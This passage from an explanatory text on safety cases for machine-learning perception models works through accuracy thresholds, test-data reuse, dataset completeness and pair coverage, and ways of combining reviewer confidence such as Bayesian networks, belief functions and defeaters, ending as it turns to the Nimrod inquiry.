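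Shahbeigi and colleagues trace a threshold through more levels, for a model that detects lane markings to keep a car in the middle of its lane. From the limit of 10⁻⁸ per hour, they derive a requirement that the estimate of the car's sideways position must not be wrong by more than 0.66 metres for more than 143 consecutive frames. They assume that errors tend to persist from one frame to the next, and calculate that the model can be wrong on at most 2.7% of frames, which means an accuracy of at least 0.973.

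Shahbeigi and colleagues adopt a requirement of 0.889. They say they balanced the calculated figure of 0.973 against safeguards elsewhere in the car and the results of offline validation. The lower requirement allows errors on 11.1% of frames, about four times as many as the calculated figure would. Other safeguards could justify this, but they do not show how much each one contributes, so a reviewer can follow the argument for 0.973 but not the reduction to 0.889.

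The case study also requires recall above 0.910 and precision above 0.995 (precision is the share of the model's detections that are correct). It derives both limits using the 2.7% error rate, which the accuracy requirement no longer guarantees. This problem is visible because the case study references the justification for each requirement. If it gave only "accuracy of at least 0.889", readers could not tell that this is below the 0.973 implied by a 2.7% error rate.

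### Reusing test data and choosing the threshold late

A test score is a fair estimate only if the developers did not use the test images to choose or improve the model. Hawkins and colleagues therefore want the verification data to stay hidden from the developers until a model is ready for release. More critical models should have more independent testers, who may need to belong to a separate team or organisation.

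The verification data is kept secret so that developers can't train the model on it. If they know that the model fails on a particular picture of a cyclist in fog, they can add that picture to the training data and produce a model that gets it right but may still miss other cyclists in fog. The score on the verification data then goes up, while accuracy on the road may hardly change.

Reusing test images can mislead even when nobody trains on them. Suppose 20 versions of the person detector all have an accuracy over the domain just below 0.93, so the domain goal is false for every one. Each has about a 4% chance of getting the 944 correct answers that the exact method requires. If the manufacturer tests each version on a fresh sample and submits the best result, the chance that at least one passes is more than half. If it tests every version on the same images, the chance is usually lower,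 because similar versions make similar mistakes, but it is still well above 4%.

The manufacturer of the self-driving car did this on a small scale when it chose version 2 over version 3. With only two versions and a gap of 13 people, luck probably made little difference, but the manufacturer should still test version 2 on new images before relying on its score.

Reusing the verification images does not affect the test-set goal, which concerns only version 2's results on those images. However, it weakens the inference from that goal to the domain goal. The safety case should therefore include a goal about how developers handled the data, such as "No developer of version 2 had access to the verification images before the final test". Paterson and colleagues include a more general goal that verification was independent of development. Access records could support it or show that it was false.

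If a manufacturer sets the threshold after seeing the test result, the test cannot count against the model. Suppose version 2 scores 0.938 and the manufacturer then writes "accuracy is at least 0.93". The goal is true and the test was fair, but the manufacturer would have written 0.92 if the score had been 0.925. A reader of the finished safety case would not notice, because the goal looks the same whether it was written before or after the test.

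The lane-marking threshold of 0.889 is open to this suspicion because Shahbeigi and colleagues took validation results into account when they chose it. They may have had good reasons, since early results can show that a requirement is unnecessarily strict, and Hawkins and colleagues accept that engineers may need to reconsider the requirements after verification. A threshold chosen after seeing results can still be right if its derivation would have led to the same number whatever the model had scored. The manufacturer should then record the old threshold, the new one and the reason for the change, and retest the model on data not used in the decision.

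### The difference between 0.929 and 0.931

A sharp threshold seems to treat nearly identical models as completely different. The test-set goal is false for a model that gets 929 of 1,000 images right and true for one that gets 931 right. A critic might say that safety comes in degrees and that a true-or-false goal hides this.

The critic is right that safety doesn't change sharply at the threshold. In Pai's calculation, raising the miss rate per image from 0.124 to 0.125 raises the probability of missing a sign from about 2.0 to 2.1 in 10,000. But a goal with a threshold is a proposition that a quantity is at least a certain size, and this can be plainly true or false even if safety barely changes at that size. A bridge with a limit of 10 tonnes will not collapse under a lorry that weighs 10.01 tonnes, yet "This lorry weighs at most 10 tonnes" is still false.

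Someone must eventually decide whether to use the model, so even a goal of "about 0.93" requires a sharp cutoff. If the goal is vague, each reviewer will choose that cutoff privately, and the manufacturer will learn what it was only after the decision. Publishing an exact threshold at least allows people to argue about it beforehand.

The statistics also reduce the contrast between results just below and just above the threshold. The 95% lower bounds for 929 and 931 correct answers are about 0.914 and 0.916. Neither result supports the domain goal, so a reviewer who follows the exact method would treat the two models alike. There is still a sharp cutoff, now at 944 correct answers, but a model that just misses it can be tested on more images. If its accuracy really is above 0.93, a large enough test will probably show it.

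The safety case can report the score as well as the verdict. A reviewer who sees 0.929 may ask whether the threshold included a safety margin, and whether the model might be acceptable with a lower speed limit or a second sensor. The manufacturer would then have to change the argument openly, by deriving a new threshold for the slower car, instead of declaring 0.929 close enough.

A team whose model scores 0.929 still has a strong incentive to get two more images right in the easiest way, perhaps by improving the model's answers on empty streets, even though the same effort might have reduced the number of pedestrians the model misses at night. Separate recall goals for each condition would weaken this incentive, but each goal would also need a threshold.

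## Test completeness and dataset conformance as goals

Checking a recall goal for a particular condition requires test images from that condition. If the test set has no images of people at night in heavy rain, the results can't be used to estimate how many people the model would miss in those conditions. A safety case therefore needs goals about the test data too, and an obvious one is "The test data are complete".

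No dataset for a camera on public roads is literally complete. Paterson and colleagues accept that nobody can supply every possible input in an open world, and *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) makes the same point about driving situations. So an author who calls a dataset "complete" must mean something weaker, perhaps that it includes every kind of situation that matters.

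The weaker goal is not decidable. A reviewer could show that it is false by thinking of an important situation missing from the data, such as a person carrying a mattress. But no evidence could show that the goal is satisfied, because nobody has a list of every situation that matters. A reviewer who can't think of a missing situation may have overlooked one.

The goal "The test data are complete with respect to this list" can be judged true or false, provided each item on the list is clear enough to recognise in an image. Anyone with the images and the list can check it by counting. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* takes this approach by requiring tests to cover the essential scenarios set out in the system's design. But such a goal does not cover anything missing from the list.

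### Four kinds of data requirement

Hawkins and colleagues divide data requirements into four kinds. "Accuracy" here refers to the data and their labels, whereas in the previous section it referred to the model's answers.

| Kind | What it concerns | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | How well the data match the setting where the system will work | X-ray images are representative of those from machine types A, B and C, which UK hospitals use |
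| Completeness | Whether the data cover the listed conditions | Developers gather images at all times of day, in sunlight, under cloud, on rural roads with headlights and under urban street lighting |
| Accuracy | Whether the labels and measurements are right | Labellers record a pedestrian's position as the edge of the body closest to the roadway |
| Balance | How the samples are distributed | A model that predicts kidney failure needs a set mix of male and female patients (in one real case, 93.6% of the patients in the training data were male) |

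A reviewer can check the list of four light conditions in the completeness example, but could not check "all times of day" because it does not specify whether one morning image is enough or every hour needs its own.

Another completeness requirement from Hawkins and colleagues concerns a model that predicts how long patients with liver failure will live. The data must include patients with bilirubin levels "across the range of [5.13, 32.49]". (Bilirubin is a waste product that builds up in the blood when the liver fails to clear it.) The limits are precise, but the requirement doesn't specify how many patients to include or how their levels should be spread across the range. A dataset of 1,000 patients might have 998 with levels below 10, one at 20 and one at 32.49. One reviewer could say it spans the range, while another could object that the upper half is almost empty.

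The author could divide the range into four equal bands, with boundaries at 11.97, 18.81 and 25.65, and require at least 50 patients in each. The dataset with 998 low readings would then clearly fail. Hawkins and colleagues want developers to justify how they divide a continuous range. Wide bands can hide gaps, but narrowing them increases the number of patients needed.

### Conformance as a conjunction

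A dataset *conforms* if it meets every requirement set for it, so the conformance goal is a conjunction of smaller goals joined by "and". Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving*, give a simple example from Qualcomm, which makes chips for cars. A dataset for training and validating a model must contain at least 10,000 images, all of them fully annotated:

Pass ⇔ (total images ≥ 10,000) AND (annotated images = total images).

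A dataset of 9,000 annotated images fails, and so does one of 11,000 images if only 9,500 are annotated. The second dataset has more images than it needs, but under this rule the surplus cannot make up for the missing annotations, as it could if the rule used an average score.

Suppose the manufacturer of the self-driving car collects a new set of 4,000 test images for the person detector, half of which show a person. Its conformance goal could have these four sub-goals:

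- **Relevance:** "Every image comes from the camera model installed in the car, mounted at the same height."
- **Completeness:** "Every pair of values in the coverage list occurs in at least one image that shows a person."
- **Accuracy:** "Independent checkers found at most 2 wrong labels in a random sample of 500 images."
- **Balance:** "Between 38% and 42% of the images that show a person come from night."

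Each listed requirement should be a separate goal in the diagram. The conformance goal follows deductively from these goals, because "conforms", unlike "safe", means only that the dataset meets the listed requirements.

Paterson and colleagues give five data requirements for their stop-sign detector, and some are harder to check than others. One requires images "sufficiently representative" of those from the car's camera. In *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems*, the Safety Critical Systems Club (2022) says it sometimes uses words like "appropriate" and "suitable" to keep its guidance widely applicable, and expects users to describe and justify their own interpretation. That is reasonable in guidance for many industries, but the safety case then has to include the interpretation.

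Another of the five requires equal numbers of samples for every sign in the Highway Code. In the worked example, the developers find too few images of some wildlife warning signs, so they merge these signs into a single class. The merged class may be as large as the others, but each wildlife sign still has fewer samples than a stop sign, so the data don't meet the requirement as written. The change may be harmless for a stop-sign detector, but the developers should revise the requirement openly instead of reporting that the data meet it.

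The completeness requirement is that the data represent "each viable combination" of six features, such as rain, fog and glare. The features have 4, 4, 4, 3, 3 and 3 possible values, which gives 1,728 combinations, including any that are not viable. As evidence, Paterson and colleagues describe an analysis that found too few images with heavy rain, so the developers added synthetic ones. This is useful evidence about rain, but it does not show that the data include heavy rain together with, say, a badly damaged sign and low glare.

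### Counting combinations

Hawkins and colleagues consider 43 types of road sign, seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight levels of obstruction, which makes 16,856 combinations. A systematic check might reveal that the dataset has no picture of a half-hidden 40 mph sign in light rain early in the morning. Hawkins and colleagues accept that most practical systems cannot cover every combination, and ask developers to explain why the gaps do not undermine the safety case.

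A common compromise is to cover every *pair* of values instead. Suppose the coverage list for the person detector has five conditions:

| Condition | Values | Number of values |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Day, dusk or dawn, night | 3 |
| Distance | Under 10 m, 10–20 m, 20–35 m, 35–50 m | 4 |
| Rain | None, light, heavy | 3 |
| Posture | Standing, walking, sitting, lying | 4 |
| Part of the person hidden | None, up to half, more than half | 3 |

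There are 3 × 4 × 3 × 4 × 3 = 432 full combinations. To count the pairs, multiply the numbers of values for each two conditions and add the results:

12 + 9 + 12 + 9 + 12 + 16 + 12 + 12 + 9 + 12 = 115.

The first 12, for example, counts the pairs of a light value and a distance value.

Suppose a program checks the 4,000 images and finds 109 of the 115 pairs. The goal "Every pair occurs" is false, but "At least 90% of pairs occur" is true, because 109 out of 115 is about 95%. Both goals are decidable, and an author under pressure to finish would prefer the second.

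A reviewer should ask which six pairs are missing before accepting it. Suppose each missing pair combines a person lying down with one of these conditions: dusk or dawn, night, light rain, heavy rain, a distance of 35–50 metres, or more than half of the person hidden. The test data then show people lying in the road only by day, in dry weather, fairly close and mostly visible. They include nobody who has slipped on a wet street at night, although such a person is in serious danger from a car.

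A percentage gives these six pairs the same weight as any others, and a 90% threshold allows up to 11 pairs to be missing without anyone having to justify their absence. If some pairs are impossible or irrelevant, the author can remove them from the list one at a time and record the reason for each. The goal can then require every remaining pair, and a reviewer can dispute individual exclusions.

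A dataset could cover all 115 pairs and still leave 416 of the 432 full combinations untested, because each image of a person contains ten pairs and 16 carefully chosen images are enough to include every pair. A pair that occurs in only one image also gives almost no information about recall, since the model either finds that person or doesn't. An author who wants a recall goal for people lying down at night needs to set a minimum number of such images, using the sampling arithmetic for accuracy thresholds.

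### What happened when researchers added harder data

In *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, Sahu and Carlan (2024) tested whether filling gaps in test data exposes faults that the original data miss. They define a good test dataset as one that tests the system on problematic inputs, so they expect the model's measured performance to fall when they add such data.

Their first model recognised stop signs. The initial test data came from the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, a public collection of images of 43 kinds of sign. The model's false negative rate, the share of stop signs it missed, was 3.33%. The data contained no snow, so the researchers added artificial snow to the images, and the rate rose to 32.6%.

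They also altered images with noise calculated to fool the model, which then detected a stop sign that wasn't there in about 26% of cases. In another test, they generated images to trigger patterns of activity in the neural network that the original data had not, and the model missed 98.33% of the stop signs in those images.

The second model marked which pixels in an image from the front of a train belong to the track and to other objects. Sahu and Carlan trained it on 4,200 images from RailSem19, a public railway dataset, and tested it on 1,000. Its mean intersection over union was 57.68%, where a perfect model scores 100%. For each type of object, this metric divides the number of pixels that both the model and the correct labels assign to that type by the number that either assigns to it, and averages the results.

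The railway data contained 712 of the 714 pairs of labels, which made it almost complete by the researchers' measure of pair coverage, but its weather labels included only sun, rain and cloud. When the researchers added artificial fog to every test image, the score fell to 43.87%. Random noise, which imitates a faulty sensor, reduced it to under 5%.

The 99.7% coverage figure was correct, but it did not reflect the problem with fog because fog was not on the list of labels. Adding "fog" would have lowered the coverage for the same images. Sahu and Carlan note that they selected the labels by hand and that a proper assessment should include every label relevant to the operating domain.

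Both case studies were small, and the snow and fog were synthetic. Real fog might affect the railway model more or less than synthetic fog, and the researchers say that a real project should collect real data. A lower score is also weak evidence that the new images belong in the test, because any model will do badly on images that nobody could read. Some of the images behind the 98.33% figure may not resemble anything a car's camera would record. Sahu and Carlan advise checking whether artificial attacks could occur in the operating domain, and the same check makes sense for all synthetic data. A completeness goal that allows synthetic images therefore also needs a relevance goal.

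### Completeness criteria since 2024

More recent work has focused on turning regulators' wording into criteria that a program can check. Guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) calls for test data that cover the whole operating domain "with the necessary level of completeness and representativeness", but does not specify the level. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a strict one. Engineers divide each condition into ranges, list every combination, remove those that are impossible or irrelevant to safety, and require at least one data point in each remaining combination.

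The team, from the German Aerospace Center, tried this on VerticalCAS, an experimental system that advises pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. Five variables describe each encounter: the difference in altitude, the two aircraft's vertical speeds, the time until the aircraft are closest, and the system's previous advice. Dividing these into 100, 32, 32, 60 and 9 values gives 55,296,000 combinations.

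The researchers reduced the other aircraft's vertical speed and the previous advice to a single value each, which left 192,000 combinations. They then removed encounters where the aircraft were moving apart or could not come dangerously close in the time available, leaving 76,416. Their existing simulation data had 1.97 million rows but covered only 2,001 of these combinations, or 2.62%. They expected a low figure because nobody had designed the simulations for coverage. The goal "Every required combination occurs" was false, and the program could list all 74,415 gaps for engineers to fill.

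Stefani and colleagues say their reduction discards no combination relevant to safety. This depends on the other aircraft flying level, as it did in their simulations. A descending aircraft normally moves away from one above it, but not if the upper aircraft is descending faster. The variable's stated range includes descents of up to 3,200 feet a minute. All 76,416 combinations could therefore be present even if nobody had tested an encounter with a descending aircraft. The researchers describe the study as a proof of concept, but a manufacturer using this method would need to defend each reduction as carefully as the final count.

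The same group deals with representativeness in another paper. A dataset can contain every combination and still have far too few night images for its overall score to be a fair estimate. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*, measure the mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D = Σ P(x) · log(P(x) / Q(x)),

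where P(x) is the share of cases that should have value x and Q(x) is the share in the data. D is 0 when the two match exactly. The researchers suggest calling a value below 0.05 "excellent" and one from 0.05 to 0.15 "good", down to "fail" at 0.5 or more. They present these as guidance for engineers, because EASA sets no thresholds.

The person detector shows why a general-purpose scale needs care. A quarter of the people in its original test images appeared at night, compared with an assumed 40% on the road. Using natural logarithms,

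D = 0.6 · ln(0.6 / 0.75) + 0.4 · ln(0.4 / 0.25) ≈ 0.054,

which counts as "good". Yet correcting for this mismatch lowered the estimate of recall from 92% to 89%, enough to miss a 90% threshold. How much mismatch is acceptable depends on how differently the model performs by day and by night, which the divergence does not measure.

A standard significance test would not avoid the problem. Stefani and colleagues found the chi-squared test unsuitable for large datasets. If 41% of the images were taken at night instead of the intended 40%, the difference is not significant with 1,000 images but is highly significant with 100,000. They also report that in an earlier study by EASA and Collins Aerospace, the choice of significance level could change whether data passed. An author who uses such a test in a goal has to set the significance level beforehand.

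Engineers can now state completeness more exactly than the 2021 AMLAS guidance did, and can get a list of what is missing. They still have to choose the conditions, the divisions and the acceptable mismatch.

### Three meanings of "complete"

People also use "complete" for properties unrelated to the range of conditions in the data. A project manager may call testing complete when the developers have run every planned test. In theoretical computer science, a test is *complete* if everything that meets the intended goal passes it, and *sound* if everything that passes it meets the intended goal. *From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026), a paper on measuring the capabilities of AI systems, uses these definitions.

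Suppose the intended goal is that a model answers correctly for every image from the operating domain, and a model passes the test by answering correctly for all 4,000 test images. The three meanings then give three different goals:

| Meaning of "complete" | Goal | Is it true? |
|---|---|---|
| The data cover the listed conditions | "Every pair of values in the coverage list occurs in the test data" | No, six pairs are missing |
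| The developers have run every planned test | "The developers have tested version 2 on all 4,000 images" | Yes, if the test records show this |
| Everything that meets the intended goal passes | "Every model that is correct throughout the operating domain passes the test" | Yes, if every label is right and every image is from the operating domain |

Let G be the set of models that meet the intended goal and T the set that pass the test. The test is complete if G ⊆ T and sound if T ⊆ G. Sunehag gives the example of a program that must calculate a function correctly for every input. A finite set of correct unit tests is complete, because every correct program passes. But it isn't sound if it leaves some inputs untested, because a program could store the answers to the tests and return wrong answers for all other inputs.

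By this definition, even a test with one correctly labelled image is complete, since a model that is always right will label it correctly. Missing pairs don't affect completeness, but a wrong label does, because a perfect model would then fail the test.

Safety reviewers mostly want a test to be sound, meaning that any model that passes it meets the goal. Better coverage of conditions brings a test closer to being sound. For example, adding images of people lying in the road at night excludes some bad models that would have passed before. A model that fails a complete test does not meet the intended goal, but a model that passes may not meet it either.

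Tests with an accuracy threshold are usually neither sound nor complete, because a model slightly below the threshold can pass by luck and one slightly above it can fail.

An author can avoid the confusion by leaving out the word "complete" and stating what the data contain, which tests the developers have run, or what passing the tests would show.

### When the criteria are wrong

A dataset can meet every requirement and still be unsuitable if the requirements are wrong. The bilirubin example gives no unit, but 5.13 to 32.49 is roughly the normal range for healthy adults in micromoles per litre. The model is for patients with liver failure, whose levels are often many times higher. A dataset with 50 patients in each of the four bands would conform without including anyone with an above-normal level. Hawkins and colleagues offer the range only as an illustration and call it a minimum, but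 a real project could easily copy a range from the wrong reference table.

They guard against this by dividing the claim that the data are sufficient into two goals: that the data satisfy the data requirements, and that the requirements are themselves sufficient. The international specification for AI in road vehicles, ISO/PAS 8800, makes a similar distinction. Abbaspour and colleagues explain that *verification* confirms that a product meets its specified requirements, while *validation* confirms that it meets the requirements of its intended use. Under the specification, developers also analyse datasets at several stages for shortcomings that could affect safety, according to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026).

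Hawkins and colleagues state the second goal as the data requirements being sufficient to ensure that developers can build a model that meets its safety requirements. This wording suits training data, but developers use test data to find out where a model they have already built fails. A better goal for test data would be "A model that fails to meet its safety requirements would probably fail a test on data that meet these criteria".

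This goal is hard to decide because it covers failures that nobody has thought of. An author can support it with narrower goals that are decidable:

- **"Three independent experts reviewed the coverage list and proposed no further conditions."** Signed reviews would settle this, but all three experts might overlook the same thing.
- **"The list includes every condition that police recorded as a factor in the city's pedestrian accidents from 2021 to 2025."** Anyone can compare the two lists. Police records may omit conditions that confuse cameras but not human drivers, such as a picture of a person on the side of a bus.
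- **"Adding fog, low sun or a dirty lens to the test images lowers recall by less than two percentage points."** The developers can measure this for each condition they name. The equivalent goal for the railway model would have been false, because fog lowered its score by about 14 points.

Another approach is to check the list against ordinary driving. *What Did I Learn?* (2025) describes two measures from de Gelder and colleagues. One estimates how much of the operating domain the recorded scenarios cover. The other tests the list itself by estimating how much of the driving data its scenario categories cover. For the person detector, the goal might be "In 3,000 randomly chosen scenes from new drives, every person's posture is on the coverage list". A single person on a skateboard who was not standing, walking, sitting or lying would make it false. If the goal is true and the scenes are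 independent, people in unlisted postures probably appear in at most about one scene in 1,000.

This check works well for a missing value but badly for a missing condition. The list covers posture, so a person crawling across the road would not fit any of its entries. But it doesn't cover clothing, so a person in a dark coat fits under "night, 20–35 m, heavy rain, walking, none hidden". The check would succeed even if the model missed everyone in dark clothes. To find that problem, someone has to look at the people the model misses and notice what they have in common.

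The narrower goals should support the general claim that the criteria are sufficient, not replace it. A reviewer who notices that the criteria omit dark clothing can then accept every narrower goal and still reject the general claim.

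## Confidence, undecided goals and goals that stop being true

Some people object to true-or-false goals because safety is a matter of degree. A threshold resolves this objection for degrees of performance, but not for degrees of doubt. A reviewer who has read a test report may be fairly sure but not certain that the model is accurate enough, and neither "true" nor "false" seems to describe her opinion.

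Her confidence in a goal is separate from whether the goal is true. Suppose she is 80% confident that version 2's accuracy over its operating domain is at least 0.93. The accuracy is a definite number, so the goal is either true or false, and the 80% measures how strongly she believes it is true. It does not mean that the goal is 80% true or that the model is 80% safe. A colleague who has seen more tests might be 99% confident in the same goal, but if the accuracy is really 0.92, the goal is still false.

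Low accuracy and low confidence also have different remedies. Developers have to improve a model that isn't accurate enough, but more testing may be all that reviewers need to become confident enough.

### When the goal contains a probability

This reply is harder to apply to a goal such as "The press traps an operator's hands less than once in a million years". No press will run for a million years, so the author must mean a rate of fewer than one such accident per million years of operation, across many presses working in the same conditions. A reviewer can be 70% confident that the rate is this low, and that percentage describes the reviewer's belief rather than the presses.

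A single accident would not strictly disprove the goal. If the rate were exactly one accident in a million years, a press would have about a 3 in 1,000,000 chance of trapping someone's hands in its first three years. But a reviewer who heard of such an accident should become almost certain that the rate was higher.

For a machine learning model, the probability can be a definite fact. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, state goals in terms of the "probability of misclassification per random input". This probability depends on how often each kind of input occurs when people use the system, which they call its operational profile. Once the author fixes the profile and the correct answers, the model has one error rate, as in Pai's formula. Dong and colleagues argue that machine learning needs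 probabilistic claims because a model is rarely right for every possible disturbance of every input, and every practical application tolerates some risk.

Other probabilities only express belief. For example, the goal "The probability that the press's emergency-stop software contains a disabling fault is below 1 in 1,000" concerns one program, which either contains such a fault or doesn't. Unless the author means the share of faulty programs in some larger group, the figure can only be somebody's confidence, and the author hasn't specified whose. A better goal is "The emergency-stop software contains no fault that would disable it". The reviewer can then record 99.9% as her confidence in that goal.

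### Ten sub-goals at 0.95

Once reviewers express confidence as numbers, they may want to combine them. Suppose a parent goal has ten sub-goals, and a reviewer is 95% confident in each. If the sub-goals are independent, so that learning about one tells her nothing about the others, her confidence that all ten are true should be

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60.

If the ten sub-goals are not independent, the chance that all of them are true could be higher or lower. Each has a 5% chance of being false. In the worst case, no two are ever false together, and the chance that all ten are true is 1 − 10 × 0.05 = 0.50. In the best case, they are all true or all false together, and the chance is 0.95. Without knowing how the sub-goals are related, the reviewer can only be sure that the chance is at least 0.50.

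This arithmetic is useful mainly because small doubts are easy to overlook. Someone who accepts ten goals one at a time, each with 95% confidence, may not notice that there is about a 40% chance that at least one is false. To be 95% confident that all ten are true, she would need about 99.5% confidence in each.

But the answer is sensitive to numbers that usually come from personal judgement. If the reviewer had chosen 0.98 instead of 0.95, the product would be 0.82, and nobody could easily show which figure was right. The product also depends on how the author divides up the argument. If the author merges the ten goals into five broader ones and persuades the reviewer to give each of these 0.95, the product rises to 0.77 without any new evidence. This would favour the overloaded goals that GSN's single-claim rule is meant to prevent.

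If the step is deductive, the reviewer's confidence in the parent goal should be at least 0.60, because the parent is true whenever all ten sub-goals are true and might also be true when one of them is false. If the author has left out a necessary sub-goal, this minimum no longer holds. Multiplying is therefore useful as a warning that doubts accumulate, but it is a poor way to decide whether a system is safe enough to use.

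### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network can represent claims that are not independent. It is a diagram of claims joined by arrows, with a table for each claim that gives its probability for every combination of states of the claims with arrows leading to it.

Suppose the ten sub-goals concern the person detector's recall in ten different conditions, and the evidence for all of them comes from one test script. The reviewer is 95% confident that the script loaded the right version of the model. If it did, she gives each sub-goal a 99% chance of being true, independently of the others. If it did not, she gives each only 20%. Her confidence in any one sub-goal is then

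0.95 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.20 ≈ 0.95,

the same as before. But her confidence in all ten is

0.95 × 0.99¹⁰ + 0.05 × 0.20¹⁰ ≈ 0.86,

well above 0.60, because most of the doubt about each sub-goal is the same doubt about the script.

The network can also show how finding one goal false affects confidence in another. If the reviewer learns that one of the ten sub-goals is false, the probability that the script loaded the wrong version rises from 5% to about 81%. Her confidence in each of the other nine falls from 95% to about 35%, whereas simple multiplication would have left it at 95%.

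These figures are invented, and someone would have to supply them in a real review. Changing the 99% to 97% reduces the confidence in all ten from 0.86 to 0.70, although few reviewers could explain why they chose one figure over the other. The network makes the reviewer's assumptions consistent and visible, but they may still be inaccurate.

### Belief functions and a missing sub-goal

In ordinary probability, a reviewer who is 70% confident that a goal is true must be 30% confident that it is false. Dempster–Shafer theory lets her leave some of that 30% uncommitted. She might assign 0.7 to "true", 0.1 to "false" and 0.2 to "don't know". Her *belief* in the goal is then 0.7, and its *plausibility* is 0.9, the sum of "true" and "don't know". If nobody has investigated a goal, its belief is 0 and its plausibility is 1, whereas a single probability of 50% could reflect either no investigation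 or a long one with mixed results.

Dempster's rule combines evidence from independent sources. If two inspectors each assign 0.7 to "true" and 0.3 to "don't know", the combined belief is 1 − 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.91. The calculation would be wrong if the second inspector had merely read the first one's report.

Researchers have used such rules to calculate confidence in GSN arguments. Cheng, Schuster and Burton (2021), in *Logically Sound Arguments for the Effectiveness of ML Safety Measures*, show how the result can mislead. Their example is a detector that draws a box around each pedestrian. If the box is too small, the car might treat part of the pedestrian as empty road, so extra software makes every box 1.9 times as wide and 1.2 times as high. The parent goal is that the enlarged boxes cover pedestrians throughout the operating domain. It has two sub-goals:

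- The training data are a faithful approximation of the operating domain.
- In the training data, the enlarged boxes always cover the boxes that people drew as labels.

Cheng and colleagues translated the argument into logic and checked it with a theorem prover. The parent goal did not follow from the sub-goals, even when they took the first sub-goal to mean that any behaviour the detector shows throughout the training data also holds throughout the operating domain. The missing claim was that each labelled box covers the pedestrian. If a labeller had left a pedestrian's arm outside the box, the enlarged box could cover the whole label and still miss the arm. They also had to add the rule that if A covers B and B covers C, then A covers C.

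A reviewer who was 100% confident in the two original sub-goals might use Dempster's rule to calculate 100% confidence in the parent, despite the gap. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the calculated figure can only be an upper bound. This is right if the figure is supposed to measure how well the argument supports the goal. It is not an upper bound on the probability that the goal is true, since the boxes might cover pedestrians for reasons the argument leaves out. Bayesian networks and simple multiplication have the same weakness, because neither accounts for a sub-goal that nobody has written.

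### Confidence arguments

An author can also explain in words why a reviewer should trust a link in the GSN diagram. In the method that Graydon published with Hawkins, Kelly and Knight in 2011, the author marks the link and attaches the explanation as a separate *confidence argument*. For a link between a test report and a goal about version 2, the confidence argument might claim that the testers were independent of the developers and that the script loaded version 2. This keeps the main argument short, and a reader who doubts the test can check the confidence argument.

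Rushby finds claims with a similar purpose in the aviation guidelines DO-178C. One objective is that engineers can verify the software requirements. Meeting this objective gives a reviewer more reason to trust the checks on whether the requirements are correct, though it does not make them correct.

It is not always clear which of the two arguments a claim belongs in. Independent testers make a report more convincing, but the report might be correct without them. But if the script loaded the wrong version, the report doesn't directly support any goal about version 2. A claim that is necessary for the step belongs in the main argument, where every reviewer will see it.

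### Defeaters

Assurance 2.0, a method of building assurance cases that Bloomfield and Rushby helped to develop, requires "indefeasible confidence" in the top claim, which is more than a high level of confidence. According to Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024), in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation in Assurance 2.0*, reviewers must be confident that the claim is true and that no overlooked or unresolved doubt could change this judgement.

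A *defeater* is a claim that gives a reason to doubt part of an argument, such as a goal, a step or an item of evidence. It can begin as vaguely as "I think there is something wrong here". Someone then investigates it and either dismisses it or replaces it with a more specific claim, supported by its own argument.

Suppose the goal is "Version 2's accuracy over its operating domain is at least 0.93", and version 2 gets 950 of 1,000 test images right. The 95% lower confidence bound is 0.937, so the result appears to support the goal. A reviewer who suspects a problem with the sample notices that the file names contain only 20 different clip numbers, and writes the defeater "The 1,000 images come from only 20 video clips".

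If she is right, the images are not independent, and the lower bound could be as low as 0.784. The defeater is then *confirmed*, and the test no longer supports the goal, although the goal may still be true. The manufacturer has to collect images from more clips or make a weaker claim. Afterwards, it can mark the defeater as "addressed" and keep it as a comment, so later reviewers can see the original problem.

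But an engineer might point out that the camera restarts its clip numbers every day, so images with the same number come from different drives. This is a second defeater, aimed at the reviewer's reasoning about the file names. If the dates on the files confirm it, the first defeater is *refuted*. Bloomfield and colleagues warn that a second defeater achieves nothing if it only denies the first. The engineer's explanation is useful because it adds a new fact that the reviewer can check.

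If the reviewer had only reduced her confidence from 0.95 to 0.80, the manufacturer would not have known what to fix. But people can only investigate the doubts they have thought of. Reviewers who have refuted every defeater they found may have missed another, so nobody can be certain of having met the standard of indefeasible confidence. Bloomfield and colleagues compare defeaters in an argument to hazards in a system, and leave methods of searching for defeaters to a separate document.

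The standard lets developers accept a confirmed defeater as a *residual risk* if they judge it insignificant enough. Significance is again a matter of degree, so "insignificant" needs a definition, like any other vague term.

### Why the record needs "undecided"

Every properly written goal is either true or false, but a record of what reviewers have established also needs an "undecided" entry. Without it, a reviewer who has not yet seen any evidence would have to record the goal as true or false. Marking it true could let the manufacturer use the system based on a claim that nobody has examined, and marking it false would mix up untested goals with goals that failed their tests.

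The software for Assurance 2.0 marks undecided goals as "unsupported". It does this when a goal has nothing beneath it and the author has not declared it an assumption, or when a goal has a doubt attached that nobody has investigated. A parent goal counts as true only if all its sub-goals do, so a single undecided goal at the bottom can leave the top goal undecided and the case incomplete.

Even with three entries, this software sometimes records a decision as if it were a finding. It counts assumptions as true and residual risks as false, although the developers have only decided to accept them. It also treats each step and item of evidence as sound until someone attaches a defeater, so a step that an expert has checked looks the same as one that nobody has read. Recording who reviewed each step, and when, would distinguish them.

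### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, an RAF Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had probably overflowed during air-to-air refuelling and reached a hot air duct. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), an independent inquiry by the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave, examined the aircraft's safety case, which the manufacturer BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence project team had drawn up between 2001 and 2005. Haddon-Cave concluded that if they had prepared it with proper care, they would have found the danger and prevented the loss of the aircraft.

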